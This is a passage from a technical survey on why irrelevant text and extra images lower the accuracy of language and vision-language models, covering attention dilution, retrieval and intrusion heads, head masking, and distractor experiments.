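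|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 30.5% | 23.0% | 51.0% | 26.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 82.5% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | 68.5% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 91.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

On the Google questions, the largest model did equally well with random passages and repeated sentences, but hard negatives lowered its score by 14 points. On HotpotQA, random passages and hard negatives each lowered its score by 21 points. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost the same pattern.

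Repeated sentences are an unusually easy background because any normal passage stands out among them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the largest model had no trouble with random passages on the Google questions. A more likely reason is that HotpotQA questions often don't mention everything the model has to look up. If a question asks where the director of a certain film was born, the passage about the director may share hardly any words with it, and a random passage about someone else's birthplace may match it just as well.

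## What happens inside the network when irrelevant text interferes?

Irrelevant text draws attention away from the relevant tokens and can reduce how much parts of the network contribute to the right answer. Researchers have measured both effects in open models, mostly small ones. Outsiders can't examine the internals of the leading commercial models, so it's unclear how much of those models' remaining error has the same causes.

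### Attention dilution in one head

Consider one attention head and an input of n tokens. One token is the needle, and the other n − 1 are distractors that all have the same match score, c. If the needle scores c + s, the softmax formula gives it a weight of

w = e^(c+s) / (e^(c+s) + (n − 1)·e^c) = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

The common score c cancels out, so only the needle's lead s matters. With a lead of 10 points, e^s is about 22,000, so the needle gets a weight of about 0.96 among 1,000 tokens, 0.18 among 100,000 and 0.02 among a million.

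Rearranging the formula gives the lead that the needle needs to hold a chosen weight:

s = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

Only the first term depends on length, so each tenfold increase in length raises the required lead by about 2.3 points, whatever the weight. To keep its weight of 0.96 among a million tokens, the needle would need a lead of about 17 points instead of 10.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the lead can't grow without limit in an ordinary transformer. The vocabulary is finite and attention only averages vectors, so all the match scores in a trained network stay within fixed limits. Once the input is long enough, every head must spread its attention thinly. They also trained a small network with a single head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head focused sharply on the right item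 at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

The proof doesn't show at what length dilution becomes a problem. In Google's Gemma 2B, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 points on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, and the widest gap was 14.8. By the formula above, a head with the average gap can give one token at most 7 percent of its attention at that length, while a head with the widest gap could still give one token 72 percent among a million. Dilution is therefore severe in a typical head but mild in the most selective one. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval at a million tokens shows that it can be overcome.

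The calculation also leaves out most of the network. A model has many heads and layers, and later layers can build on the output of earlier ones. Real distractors also have different scores, and how close those scores are to the needle's matters more than the number of distractors. Ten distractor tokens that score 2 points below the needle receive more than half of the weight, while a thousand that score 10 points below it receive about 4 percent.

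### How sharp attention has to be

One way to counter dilution is to multiply all the match scores by a factor β before the softmax step. A larger β widens the gaps and makes attention sharper. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposes a factor of ln n. The needle's weight then becomes

w = n^s / (n^s + n − 1)

which approaches one for any lead above 1 point, however long the input. In a translation test, this scaling made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths. It helped when the model had trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and had to translate longer ones. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) adds an adjustable multiplier k to the factor, which changes the lead required to about 1/k.

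Other theories lead to a different rule. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) treat the distractors' scores as random draws from a normal distribution. The needle then has to outscore the highest-scoring distractor. The highest of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. They prove that the needle's lead must grow at least in proportion to √(log N), where N counts only the distractors that could plausibly compete.

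This is a minimum, because the combined weight of the ordinary distractors also grows. Ghaffari and colleagues call their theorem a stress test and don't claim it describes every failure of a real model.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain why the rules differ. They count N(t), the number of tokens whose score lies within t points of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical factor is

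Λ = the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all t > 0

If β is far below Λ, the head can't separate the top token from its closest competitors. If β is far above Λ, a single token takes all the attention, and the head can't combine information from several. With equal distractors, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = s, so Λ is (ln n) / s, or about 1.4 for a lead of 10 points among a million tokens. With many close competitors, Λ is higher.

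Their experiments suggest no single rule suits every model. Qwen-7B-Chat was best at predicting text beyond its training length when β grew roughly with the square of ln n or slightly faster. A 124-million-parameter model, trained from scratch with an adjustable β for each position, learned values that grew roughly with the square root of ln n.

Sharpening can also lower accuracy if the wrong token has the highest score, as Veličković and colleagues point out. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B did worse when Gao and colleagues sharpened its attention after training.

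### Dilution measured in trained models

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in inputs of up to about a million tokens. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a question. Each training input contained 256 documents, and each test input contained between 500 and 10,000.

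The model settles on the first digit of its answer at layer 19. The second column below compares the size of the relevant document's contribution with the size of that layer's whole output.

| Documents in the input | Relevant document's share of the output | At least one head ranks it first | Model names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | – | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% |
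| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

The output as a whole shrank by only about a third, so a blend of wrong documents had replaced the relevant one. With 5,000 documents, at least one head still ranked the right document first for a third of the questions, but the model named it for less than a fifth. Some of the information was still present, but the layer's averaging obscured it.

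To test this explanation, Gollapudi and colleagues trained another version with scores scaled by the logarithm of the number of documents. With 10,000 documents, it named the right one about 17 percent of the time instead of 0.2 percent. This is good evidence that dilution caused much of the collapse. The right document still received only about 2 percent of the layer's attention, so a small share can be enough for the model to name it.

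But dilution isn't the only reason for the decline. A conventional search model of the same size scored only 20.2 percent on the full collection, which suggests that the task itself had become very hard. The number of strong competitors, or hard negatives, grew with the length, from an average of fewer than one per question in the smallest collection to 24 in the full one. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent on the same test, but its attention can't be inspected, so the cause may be different.

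In the retrieval test with secret codes, Liu compared how well attention and input length explained the probability lost by the right code. In inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the attention left on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in that loss, while the logarithm of the length explained only 2 to 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right code lost hardly any probability until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, and then the loss rose steeply.

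Most of this pattern comes from inputs with a second code for the same key. Without such a conflict, attention explained at most 10 percent of the variation. Liu also didn't change the attention to see whether the answers would change, so these results show that attention predicts the loss, but not that it causes it. The same limit applies to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which found much more attention on distractors when models got simple arithmetic problems wrong than when they got them right.

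### The heads that copy relevant text

Averages over all heads can mislead, because only a few heads do most of the retrieval. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified these heads with needle tests in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They counted a head as copying a token if it attended most strongly to that token in the needle while the model was writing the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

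The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only 3 to 6 percent of the heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Between 45 and 73 percent scored zero. After further training for long inputs or for chat, largely the same heads performed retrieval.

Wu and colleagues then disabled heads to test whether retrieval depended on them. Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered every model's needle score below 50, while disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. Given Kamradt's question about San Francisco, a model without its retrieval heads gave a fluent answer unrelated to the text, suggesting the Golden Gate Bridge instead of a sandwich in Dolores Park. With fewer heads disabled, the models often returned only part of the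 needle, such as the sandwich without the park.

Disabling the heads also hurt performance on more realistic tasks. Mistral 7B got worse at answering questions about recent news articles. On exam and mathematics questions, performance changed little when the model answered at once, but it got considerably worse when the model reasoned step by step, which depends on copying details from the question and from earlier steps.

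Models with all their heads intact also made mistakes. In some cases, the retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong passage. In others, they put most of their attention on the first token of the input, and the model made something up. One would expect hard negatives to cause the first kind of error, given the small score gaps that Gao and colleagues measured in heads of this type.

A fixed list of retrieval heads is only an approximation, though. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the active heads change from one generated token to the next, and that disabling the heads active at a given step severely lowers performance.

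### An unrelated sentence before a short question

Retrieval heads can't explain why "Berlin" becomes a less likely answer after a sentence about computers, since the model recalls the capital of Germany from its training. Kukreja and colleagues traced this effect through five open base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-2 XL.

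For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a sentence containing the right answer raised the score of "Berlin" by 4.8 points, and a sentence about Paris raised it by 1.8. A false statement about Munich lowered it by 2.6. "Computers are useful." lowered it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers and simulations lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement. The single word "Calculator." lowered it by only 0.2.

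These figures are for a single prompt. The next table shows the average changes, in points, across many prompts. The short text is an unrelated fact, and the long one is a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens.

| Model | Short text: score of right answer | Short text: lead over best competitor | Long text: score of right answer | Long text: lead over best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
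| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

Whether a model answers correctly depends only on the right answer's lead, which is its score minus the best competitor's. After the short text, Llama's score for the right answer fell by 1.45 points, but the best competitor's score fell nearly as much, so the lead shrank only slightly. Qwen did slightly better with the short text. The long text reduced the lead in all five models.

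Kukreja and colleagues first checked whether the unrelated text disrupts the model's retrieval of information about Germany. Between its attention layers, a transformer has small networks that process each token separately and add associated information to it. These networks added practically the same information to the subject of the question when an irrelevant sentence came before it. They also added associated information to the token for the irrelevant word, "Computers".

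Some attention heads then copied the irrelevant words to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. To confirm that this was copying, the researchers swapped the content of one word while keeping the attention fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word. But blocking these heads didn't reliably reduce the harm from irrelevant text without also reducing the benefit of helpful text.

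Other heads, in the middle layers, select text that looks like an answer. They put 19 to 27 percent of their attention on a correct answer in a fitting sentence and about 1 percent on unrelated filler. The model therefore distinguished the filler from an answer quite well, but the score of the right answer still fell.

### Heads that weaken the right answer

To find out where the support for the right answer was lost, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head h an intrusion score:

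intrusion(h) = average of aₕ · max(0, Dₕ without the text − Dₕ with the text)

Here aₕ is the head's attention from the last position to the irrelevant text, and Dₕ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's score. A head scores high if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the right answer less when that text is present. The researchers call the top-scoring heads intrusion heads.

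They split each attention head's output into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from everything else. The irrelevant part promoted words such as "Computers" but hardly affected "Berlin" directly. Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads contributed less from the question itself. This is consistent with the irrelevant text drawing attention away from the question, although the heads' output didn't change in simple proportion to their attention.

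When the researchers replaced the output of the top 20 intrusion heads with their output from a prompt without the short text, they restored 24 percent of the lost score in Llama, 18 percent in Mistral, 58 percent in Pythia and 93 percent in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same with 20 random heads restored less than 5 percent. The intrusion heads therefore contribute to the loss, but in Llama and Mistral most of it must come from elsewhere.

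Intrusion differs from contextual entrainment, an effect Niu and colleagues discovered in which a model gives a higher score to a word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B was among the 36 heads they had linked to entrainment for country and capital questions. That comparison covers one model, as does the original evidence for entrainment heads, according to *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*.

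### Switching off ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues then tried to undo the interference. They chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1 percent of the total, and left out any that also ranked high for retrieval. In these heads, they blocked attention from the last position to the added context, so that the attention went to the remaining tokens. They selected the heads using simple factual prompts and kept the same heads for four other tasks.

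For comparison, they tried an "oracle". They ran the same question without the distractors, took the whole vector at the last position in a late layer, and inserted it into the distracted run, repeating this for every token of the answer. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to distractors each method recovered, averaged over the four models of seven or eight billion parameters with available results.

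| Task | Ten heads | Top 20 heads, including some retrieval heads | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (school maths with extra steps) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (school maths with an extra sentence) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (questions with extra paragraphs) | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions with extra abstracts) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

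Masking 20 heads recovered less accuracy than masking ten, probably because some of the extra heads also retrieve useful text. The effect of masking ten heads varied greatly. In HotpotQA, it raised Llama's accuracy from 18 to 47 percent with eight extra paragraphs, compared with 68 percent without distractors, but made no difference with four. For PubMedQA, the average drops from 63 to 45 percent when it includes only conditions in which the researchers tested all three methods.

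The oracle isn't a practical remedy because it needs a copy of the question without the distractors, and anyone who has that copy can give it to the model directly. In three of the four models, the researchers inserted the clean vector just before the last two of 32 layers, when the model had almost finished computing its answer. The high recovery rate therefore shows that the damage is present in that vector at that stage, but not where it began.

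Masking ten heads doesn't require a clean copy, but someone still has to mark which part of the input to block. In a separate test, the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence and a sentence with the answer. Blocking a set of 20 intrusion heads from both sentences lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A product would therefore need a way to recognise irrelevant text, and if it could do that reliably, it could simply delete the text instead.

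### From short prompts to long inputs

In the factual prompts, the damage levelled off after a few dozen tokens of irrelevant text, whereas attention dilution should keep growing with length. On this evidence, intrusion heads can't explain why a model that does well at 128,000 tokens does worse at a million. They better explain errors in short inputs, such as a maths problem with one unnecessary sentence.

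It's also uncertain whether the mask corrects the same process in the longer tasks. On short factual prompts, masking ten heads in Llama raised the right answer's score by less than 0.02 points, a tiny fraction of the drop the irrelevant text had caused. Yet the same kind of mask recovered much of the lost accuracy in HotpotQA. The overlap between the tasks' head rankings suggests that they may involve the same heads, but those heads could have different functions in each task.

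Evidence on larger models is thin. Adding an extra sentence to school maths problems lowered accuracy from 57.8 to 40.8 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 90.0 to 84.0 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, measured on only the first token of the answer. The oracle raised both models above their normal accuracy, but Kukreja and colleagues didn't report results for masking heads in either model.

Further training may also change which heads matter. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, only six of the ten selected heads were the same as in the base model. After a long irrelevant paragraph, masking ten heads slightly lowered the right answer's score in this version but slightly raised it in the base model. Developers would have to identify the heads again for each new version of a model. None of these experiments included a model that reasons at length before it answers.

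## Why do extra images and captions change answers about a picture?

An extra image can mislead a vision-language model in two ways, which researchers call selection failure and in-context corruption. In a selection failure, the model answers from the wrong image. In in-context corruption, it identifies the relevant image but still answers worse because the others are present. In three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, five extra images lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and in at least one of those models, most of the loss wasn't due to selection failures. Irrelevant captions mainly change answers in which the model already had low confidence.

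### Early tests with many images

The first needle tests with images barely tested whether a model understood pictures. In Google's demonstration of Gemini 1.5, the needle was a line of text written across one frame of a long video, so a model could pass just by reading. *Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary photographs instead. A typical question is "For the image with a truck, is there a dog?" Only one photograph shows a truck, but some of the others may show dogs, so the model has to find the truck before it looks for a dog.

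With a single photograph, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model InternVL2-8B did about as well as a specialised object detector. As the number of photographs grew towards 100, the models' performance dropped by up to 40 percent. The position of the right photograph changed the results by up to 25 percent, and the best position varied by model. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when the right photograph was near the start, GPT-4o did worst when it was in the middle, and three open models did best when it came last in a set of at most five.

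Wu and colleagues also had one model caption every photograph without knowing the question, then had a language model answer from the captions alone. With 20 photographs, this worked at least as well as giving the photographs to the open vision-language models. The captions must have left out many details, so the open models were evidently making poor use of the images. But the two methods used different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that irrelevant images are more distracting than irrelevant text.

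The yes-or-no format makes it hard to tell why a model got an answer wrong. A model that looked at the wrong photograph and one that misjudged the right photograph give the same wrong answer, and guessing scores 50 percent. Other tests from 2024 also make it hard to separate causes. MMNeedle asks the model to locate the small picture that matches a caption in a large grid, so miscounting the rows looks the same as failing to recognise the picture. MM-NIAH hides text and pictures in long illustrated documents, which mixes two kinds of distraction. LoCoVQA adds unrelated images to a question about one image, and accuracy fell as more were added, though part of that fall could be due to the length of the input, as in most tests with long texts.

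### Putting shuffled pictures back

A newer test, COHERENCE, evaluates much stronger models. In *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Image-Text Alignment in Interleaved Multimodal Contexts*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from illustrated recipes, how-to guides, stories and science projects, shuffled them, and had models put each one back in its place. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed every picture correctly in 71.8 percent of the 6,161 documents, and GPT-5.4 did so in 71.3 percent. Gemini's success rate fell by about 4.5 percentage points with each additional picture.

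This decline isn't good evidence of distraction, because every picture in the test is needed. More pictures mean more decisions, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model has a constant 5 percent chance of mixing up each pair of neighbouring pictures. It would answer correctly 86 percent of the time with four pictures and 70 percent with eight, a loss of about four percentage points per added picture without any distraction.

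The partial scores support this explanation. Gemini's rate of perfect answers fell from 81.3 percent on the documents with the fewest pictures to 29.1 percent on those with the most. Its score for relative order fell only from 92.4 to 79.5 percent, and a random arrangement would get about 50 percent. Even in the documents with the most pictures, Gemini put most of them in roughly the right order.

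### One question with up to five extra images

To measure distraction, an experimenter has to add images without changing the task. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The questions concern sizes, counts, distances and positions, such as whether a beer bottle is on an armchair or under it, and each can be answered from one image. The researchers gave three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) that image either alone or with one, two, three or five others, and kept the wording of the question the same.

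The researchers took several precautions to make the comparison fair. The distractors mostly came from the same collection as the right image or a similar one, so that models couldn't identify the right image by its style. For four of the five datasets, they screened out distractors that could support an answer by themselves. When a question mentioned a coloured box drawn on the picture, they drew boxes in the same colours on the distractors. They also put the right image in each position equally often.

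Each question was asked several times with the answer options rotated, so that a preference for option A couldn't raise the score. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all rotations. Circular accuracy is stricter and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation. With four options, guessing scores 25 percent on the first measure and 0.4 percent on the second.

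| Model | Average accuracy, right image alone | With five distractors | Loss with five distractors | Loss with five black images | Circular accuracy, right image alone | With five distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5% | 67.4% | 13.1 points | 2.4 points | 70.7% | 51.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.4% | 65.8% | 13.6 points | 4.2 points | 70.5% | 51.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 76.8% | 63.5% | 13.3 points | 2.9 points | 69.0% | 50.0% |

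The average loss was 3.7 points with one distractor and 13.3 with five, but it varied greatly between datasets. With five distractors, the loss was 23 to 32 points on questions about where one object is in relation to another, but only 5 to 11 on one of the counting datasets.

The black images control for length. Each has the same dimensions as the distractor it replaces, so it adds the same number of tokens in the same positions. Five black images lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the loss from distractors came from what they showed. The exceptions were on that counting dataset, where black images accounted for 4.0 of the 5.2 points that Qwen2.5-VL lost and 6.1 of the 10.9 that InternVL3 lost. Black images may be unusually easy to ignore, as repeated sentences are in tests with text, so the added length of ordinary pictures could lower accuracy somewhat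 more.

### Choosing the right image is not enough

Huynh and colleagues also asked the models which image they needed to answer each question. With five distractor images, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 82 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. InternVL3 was correct 52 to 84 percent of the time and LLaVA-OneVision 26 to 34 percent, compared with 17 percent for random guessing.

Selection failure therefore can't explain most of Qwen2.5-VL's drop in accuracy. It may explain more of LLaVA-OneVision's, but that model strongly tended to choose the second image, regardless of which one was right. LLaVA-OneVision was also far worse than Qwen2.5-VL at choosing the image, yet it lost about as much accuracy when it only had to answer the questions. It probably often used the right image even when it couldn't identify it.

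The next step was to tell the model which image to use. These are Qwen2.5-VL's average scores when there were five distractors:

| Images in the input | Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right image alone | None | 80.5% |
| All six | None | 67.4% |
| All six | Use only the right image, given by number | 69.7% |
| All six | Use only the image the model had chosen | 68.8% |
| Only the image the model had chosen | None | 76.7% |

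Naming the right image recovered 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost, or 18 percent. Removing the other images recovered most of the loss, and all of it when the model had chosen correctly, so their presence in the input was enough to lower the score.

The 18 percent is probably an underestimate of how much it helps to know the right image. Naming it recovered half or more of the loss on CLEVR, which has computer-generated scenes, and on What'sUp, which tests spatial relations. On the other three datasets, accuracy was lower than with no hint, and the drop was larger with one distractor than with five. Something in the longer prompt, which also words the answer instructions differently, seems to have lowered accuracy. On the circular measure, naming the image even reduced the overall score, from 51.4 to 45.6 percent. The researchers didn't try the same prompt with a single image, which would have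 shown how much the wording alone affects accuracy.

The evidence of in-context corruption is cleaner on CLEVR, where Qwen2.5-VL picked the right image 99.4 percent of the time, but five distractors still lowered its average accuracy by 20 points. Even when the prompt named the right image, accuracy was eight points below normal.

### How a distractor reaches the answer

In these inputs, the images come before the question. The model predicts its answer from the last token, which in Qwen2.5-VL puts more than 90 percent of its attention on text. Most of that token's information about the images must therefore come through the question's tokens, which attended to the images in earlier layers. The relevant image gets 57 to 66 percent of the attention that the question's tokens give to images when there is one distractor, but only 23 to 39 percent when there are five.

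Huynh and colleagues tested whether this route matters by blocking different connections in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 (numbered from 0). They looked at 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with the right image alone but not with five distractors added, and 4,118 that it answered correctly in both cases.

| Blocked connection | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
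| From distractors to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From distractors to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| From distractors to the last token only | 3% | 2% |
| From everything earlier in the input to each image | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the text tokens' attention to the distractors corrected nearly as many answers as blocking all attention to them. Blocking only the last token's direct attention to them corrected almost none. This suggests that distractors mostly cause errors by changing how the model represents the question, before it starts to produce an answer. The intrusion heads in text models work differently, since they attend to irrelevant words directly from the last position.

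The last row shows a method from earlier research that stops images from exchanging information. It did much worse, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the method also cuts the right image off from everything before it, including the first token, where models tend to put surplus attention. In layers 0 to 8, the earlier method repaired 29 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 19 percent for keeping distractors out of the text, so images probably do interfere with each other early in the network. When the researchers applied the blocks in all 28 layers, completely cutting off distractors repaired 76 percent, and keeping them out of the text repaired 57 percent.

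The researchers ran these tests only on Qwen2.5-VL. Like the masking of intrusion heads, the method also needs someone to mark the distractors beforehand.

### Training for the same answer

Huynh and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answer with and without distractors. They call this answer consistency regularization. The quantity that the training tries to minimise is

L = L_CE + (λ/4) · Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p_N), summed over N = 1, 2, 4, 8

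L_CE is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. p₀ is the model's set of probabilities for the answer options when it sees only the right image, and p_N is the same set with N distractors. The number λ controls how much consistency counts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p₀ ‖ p_N) = Σᵢ p₀(i) · ln(p₀(i) / p_N(i))

Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 70 percent and the other three 10 percent each. With distractors, the right option drops to 40 percent and one wrong option rises to 40, while the other two stay at 10. The divergence is then 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.25. It would be zero if the distractors had changed nothing. Training treats the undistracted distribution p₀ as fixed, so this term only pulls the distracted answer towards it.

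The 12,708 training questions covered everyday scenes, science diagrams, medical images and geometry, and none came from the five test datasets. With five distractors, circular accuracy rose from 51.4 to 67.0 percent. Accuracy with a single image rose too, from 70.7 to 74.8 percent.

Most of the gain came from training with distractors rather than from the consistency term. A model trained on the same data without that term reached 64.1 percent accuracy with five distractors and 72.0 percent with none. Both trained models dropped about eight points when the distractors were added, while the original model dropped 19. The consistency term raised accuracy by about three points with or without distractors, but it didn't reduce that drop.

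The consistency term helped more on the counting dataset. With five distractors, ordinary training lowered the score from 62.7 to 55.3 percent, while training with the term raised it slightly, to 64.6. At a tenth of its best strength, the term did not improve the average score with five distractors.

### An unrelated sentence beside a picture

Irrelevant text can also interfere with a model's answer to a question about a picture. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Yinfeng Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added a random Wikipedia sentence of 13 to 30 words after yes-or-no questions about images, discarding sentences that were too similar to the image. (Bingli Wang's group, which built COHERENCE, is a different one.) In one version the sentence directly followed the question, and in another a line introduced it as a caption "possibly related to the image".

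The table shows the results on MME, a set of questions about colours, counts, positions and written text, among other things.

| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Unrelated sentence | Sentence framed as a possible caption | Change in share of "yes" answers with the framed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.5% | 78.6% | 77.6% | −7.4 points |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 79.9% | 69.3% | 59.1% | −26.4 points |
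| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 60.1% | −41.7 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.9% | 84.8% | 84.2% | −7.0 points |

All four models answered "yes" less often. Qwen2-VL-7B was unaffected by the plain sentence but changed 42 percent of its answers when the same kind of sentence was framed as a caption. The framing made little difference to LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3. On POPE, a simpler test of whether an object is in the picture, the framed sentence lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score by about eight points and the other models' scores by two or less.

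The shift toward denial reversed when Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to answer "True" or "False" instead. With the framed sentence, its share of "True" answers on POPE rose from 44 to 87 percent. The added text seems to make a particular answer word more likely, depending on how the task is worded, rather than simply making the models more inclined to deny things.

The position of the framed sentence also mattered. In a separate analysis of LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, it changed 16.5 percent of answers when it came after the question, but only 3.7 percent when it came before. A sentence placed after the question is the last text the model processes before answering, apart from any closing instructions.

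### A straight-line rule for the answer margin

To explain the one-sided errors, Wang and colleagues looked at the answer margin, the gap between the model's scores for its two most favoured answers. For a yes-or-no question, they define it as

m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive margin means "yes", and a margin near zero means that the model is nearly undecided. They plotted the margin with the added text, m_c, against the margin without it, m₀, for every question. The points lay close to a straight line:

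m_c ≈ a · m₀ + b

This rule is affine, meaning that it multiplies the margin by one constant, a, and adds another, b. For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE with the framed sentence, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, and the line explained about 90 percent of the variation. Multiplying by 0.55 shrinks every margin, which makes the model less certain either way, and adding −1.05 shifts every margin towards "no".

For example, a weak "yes" with a margin of 1 becomes 0.55 − 1.05 = −0.50, which is a "no". A strong "yes" with a margin of 3 becomes 0.60 and stays a "yes". A "no" with a margin of −3 becomes −2.70 and stays a "no". The model changes its answer only if the original margin lies between 0 and −b/a, or about 1.9, so nearly all the changes go from "yes" to "no". The data fit this pattern, with 42 percent of answers changing among the questions with the smallest margins, compared with 0.1 percent among those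 with the largest.

Wang and colleagues suggest that softmax attention could produce such a line. Added tokens take some share of the attention, and the original tokens keep the rest, λ. The output of an attention head is then λ times the old output plus (1 − λ) times whatever the added text contributes. If the later layers turn this output into a margin in a roughly linear way, then

a = λ and b = (1 − λ) · m_text

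where m_text is the margin that the added text would produce by itself. With the values for POPE, the added text would hold 45 percent of the attention and favour "no" by about 2.3 points.

This derivation shows how a straight line could arise, but it doesn't prove that it arises this way. One of the paper's controls complicates the explanation. Adding only the line announcing a caption, with no caption after it, gave a slope of 0.58 and changed 13.5 percent of answers. Including the unrelated sentence gave similar results, with a slope of 0.55 and 16.5 percent of answers changed. Most of the effect in the framed version therefore seems to come from the announcement, not the sentence. Without the "possibly related" wording, the sentence mattered more, as 14.5 percent of answers changed with it and 6.7 percent without it.

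Even text that correctly stated whether the object was in the picture shrank the margins, with a slope of 0.63. The slope was 0.55 for irrelevant text and 0.37 for text that contradicted the picture.

The straight line fits some models much better than others. For Qwen2-VL-7B with the framed sentence, the line explained only 42 percent of the variation on MME, the test where that model's accuracy fell most. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the main results for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, the framed sentence changed only 2.3 percent of answers, compared with 16.5 percent in the detailed analysis. The main results use the model's written answers, while the detailed analysis appears to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the two methods don't always give the same answer.

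### Which answers a caption changes

A caption that looks irrelevant might still contain a clue or contradict the picture, which makes it hard to tell what caused a changed answer. *Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset built to rule this out. An AI model wrote questions about photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. A model then answered each question from the image alone, from the caption alone and from both. The researchers kept a question about an image only if the model answered correctly both times it had the image and incorrectly when it had only the caption. About three-quarters of all candidate questions failed this kind of check. Two people checked 250 of the remaining questions and found that about 97 percent met the standard.

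Zhou and colleagues measured distraction as the share of a model's correct answers that became wrong with the caption added. They also wrote 125 captions by hand to lead the model towards a wrong option without giving any information about the right one.

| Model | Accuracy from image alone, main set | Correct answers lost, main set | Correct answers lost, tempting captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88% | 3.4% | 11.3% |
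| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 5.4% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82% | 6.4% | 29.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78% | 5.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71% | 9.1% | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68% | 10.8% | 40.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 11.7% |

Models that were better at reading the image lost fewer of their correct answers. Across 70 combinations of model, subject and type of question, a single line fitted the results well:

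share of correct answers lost ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy without the extra material

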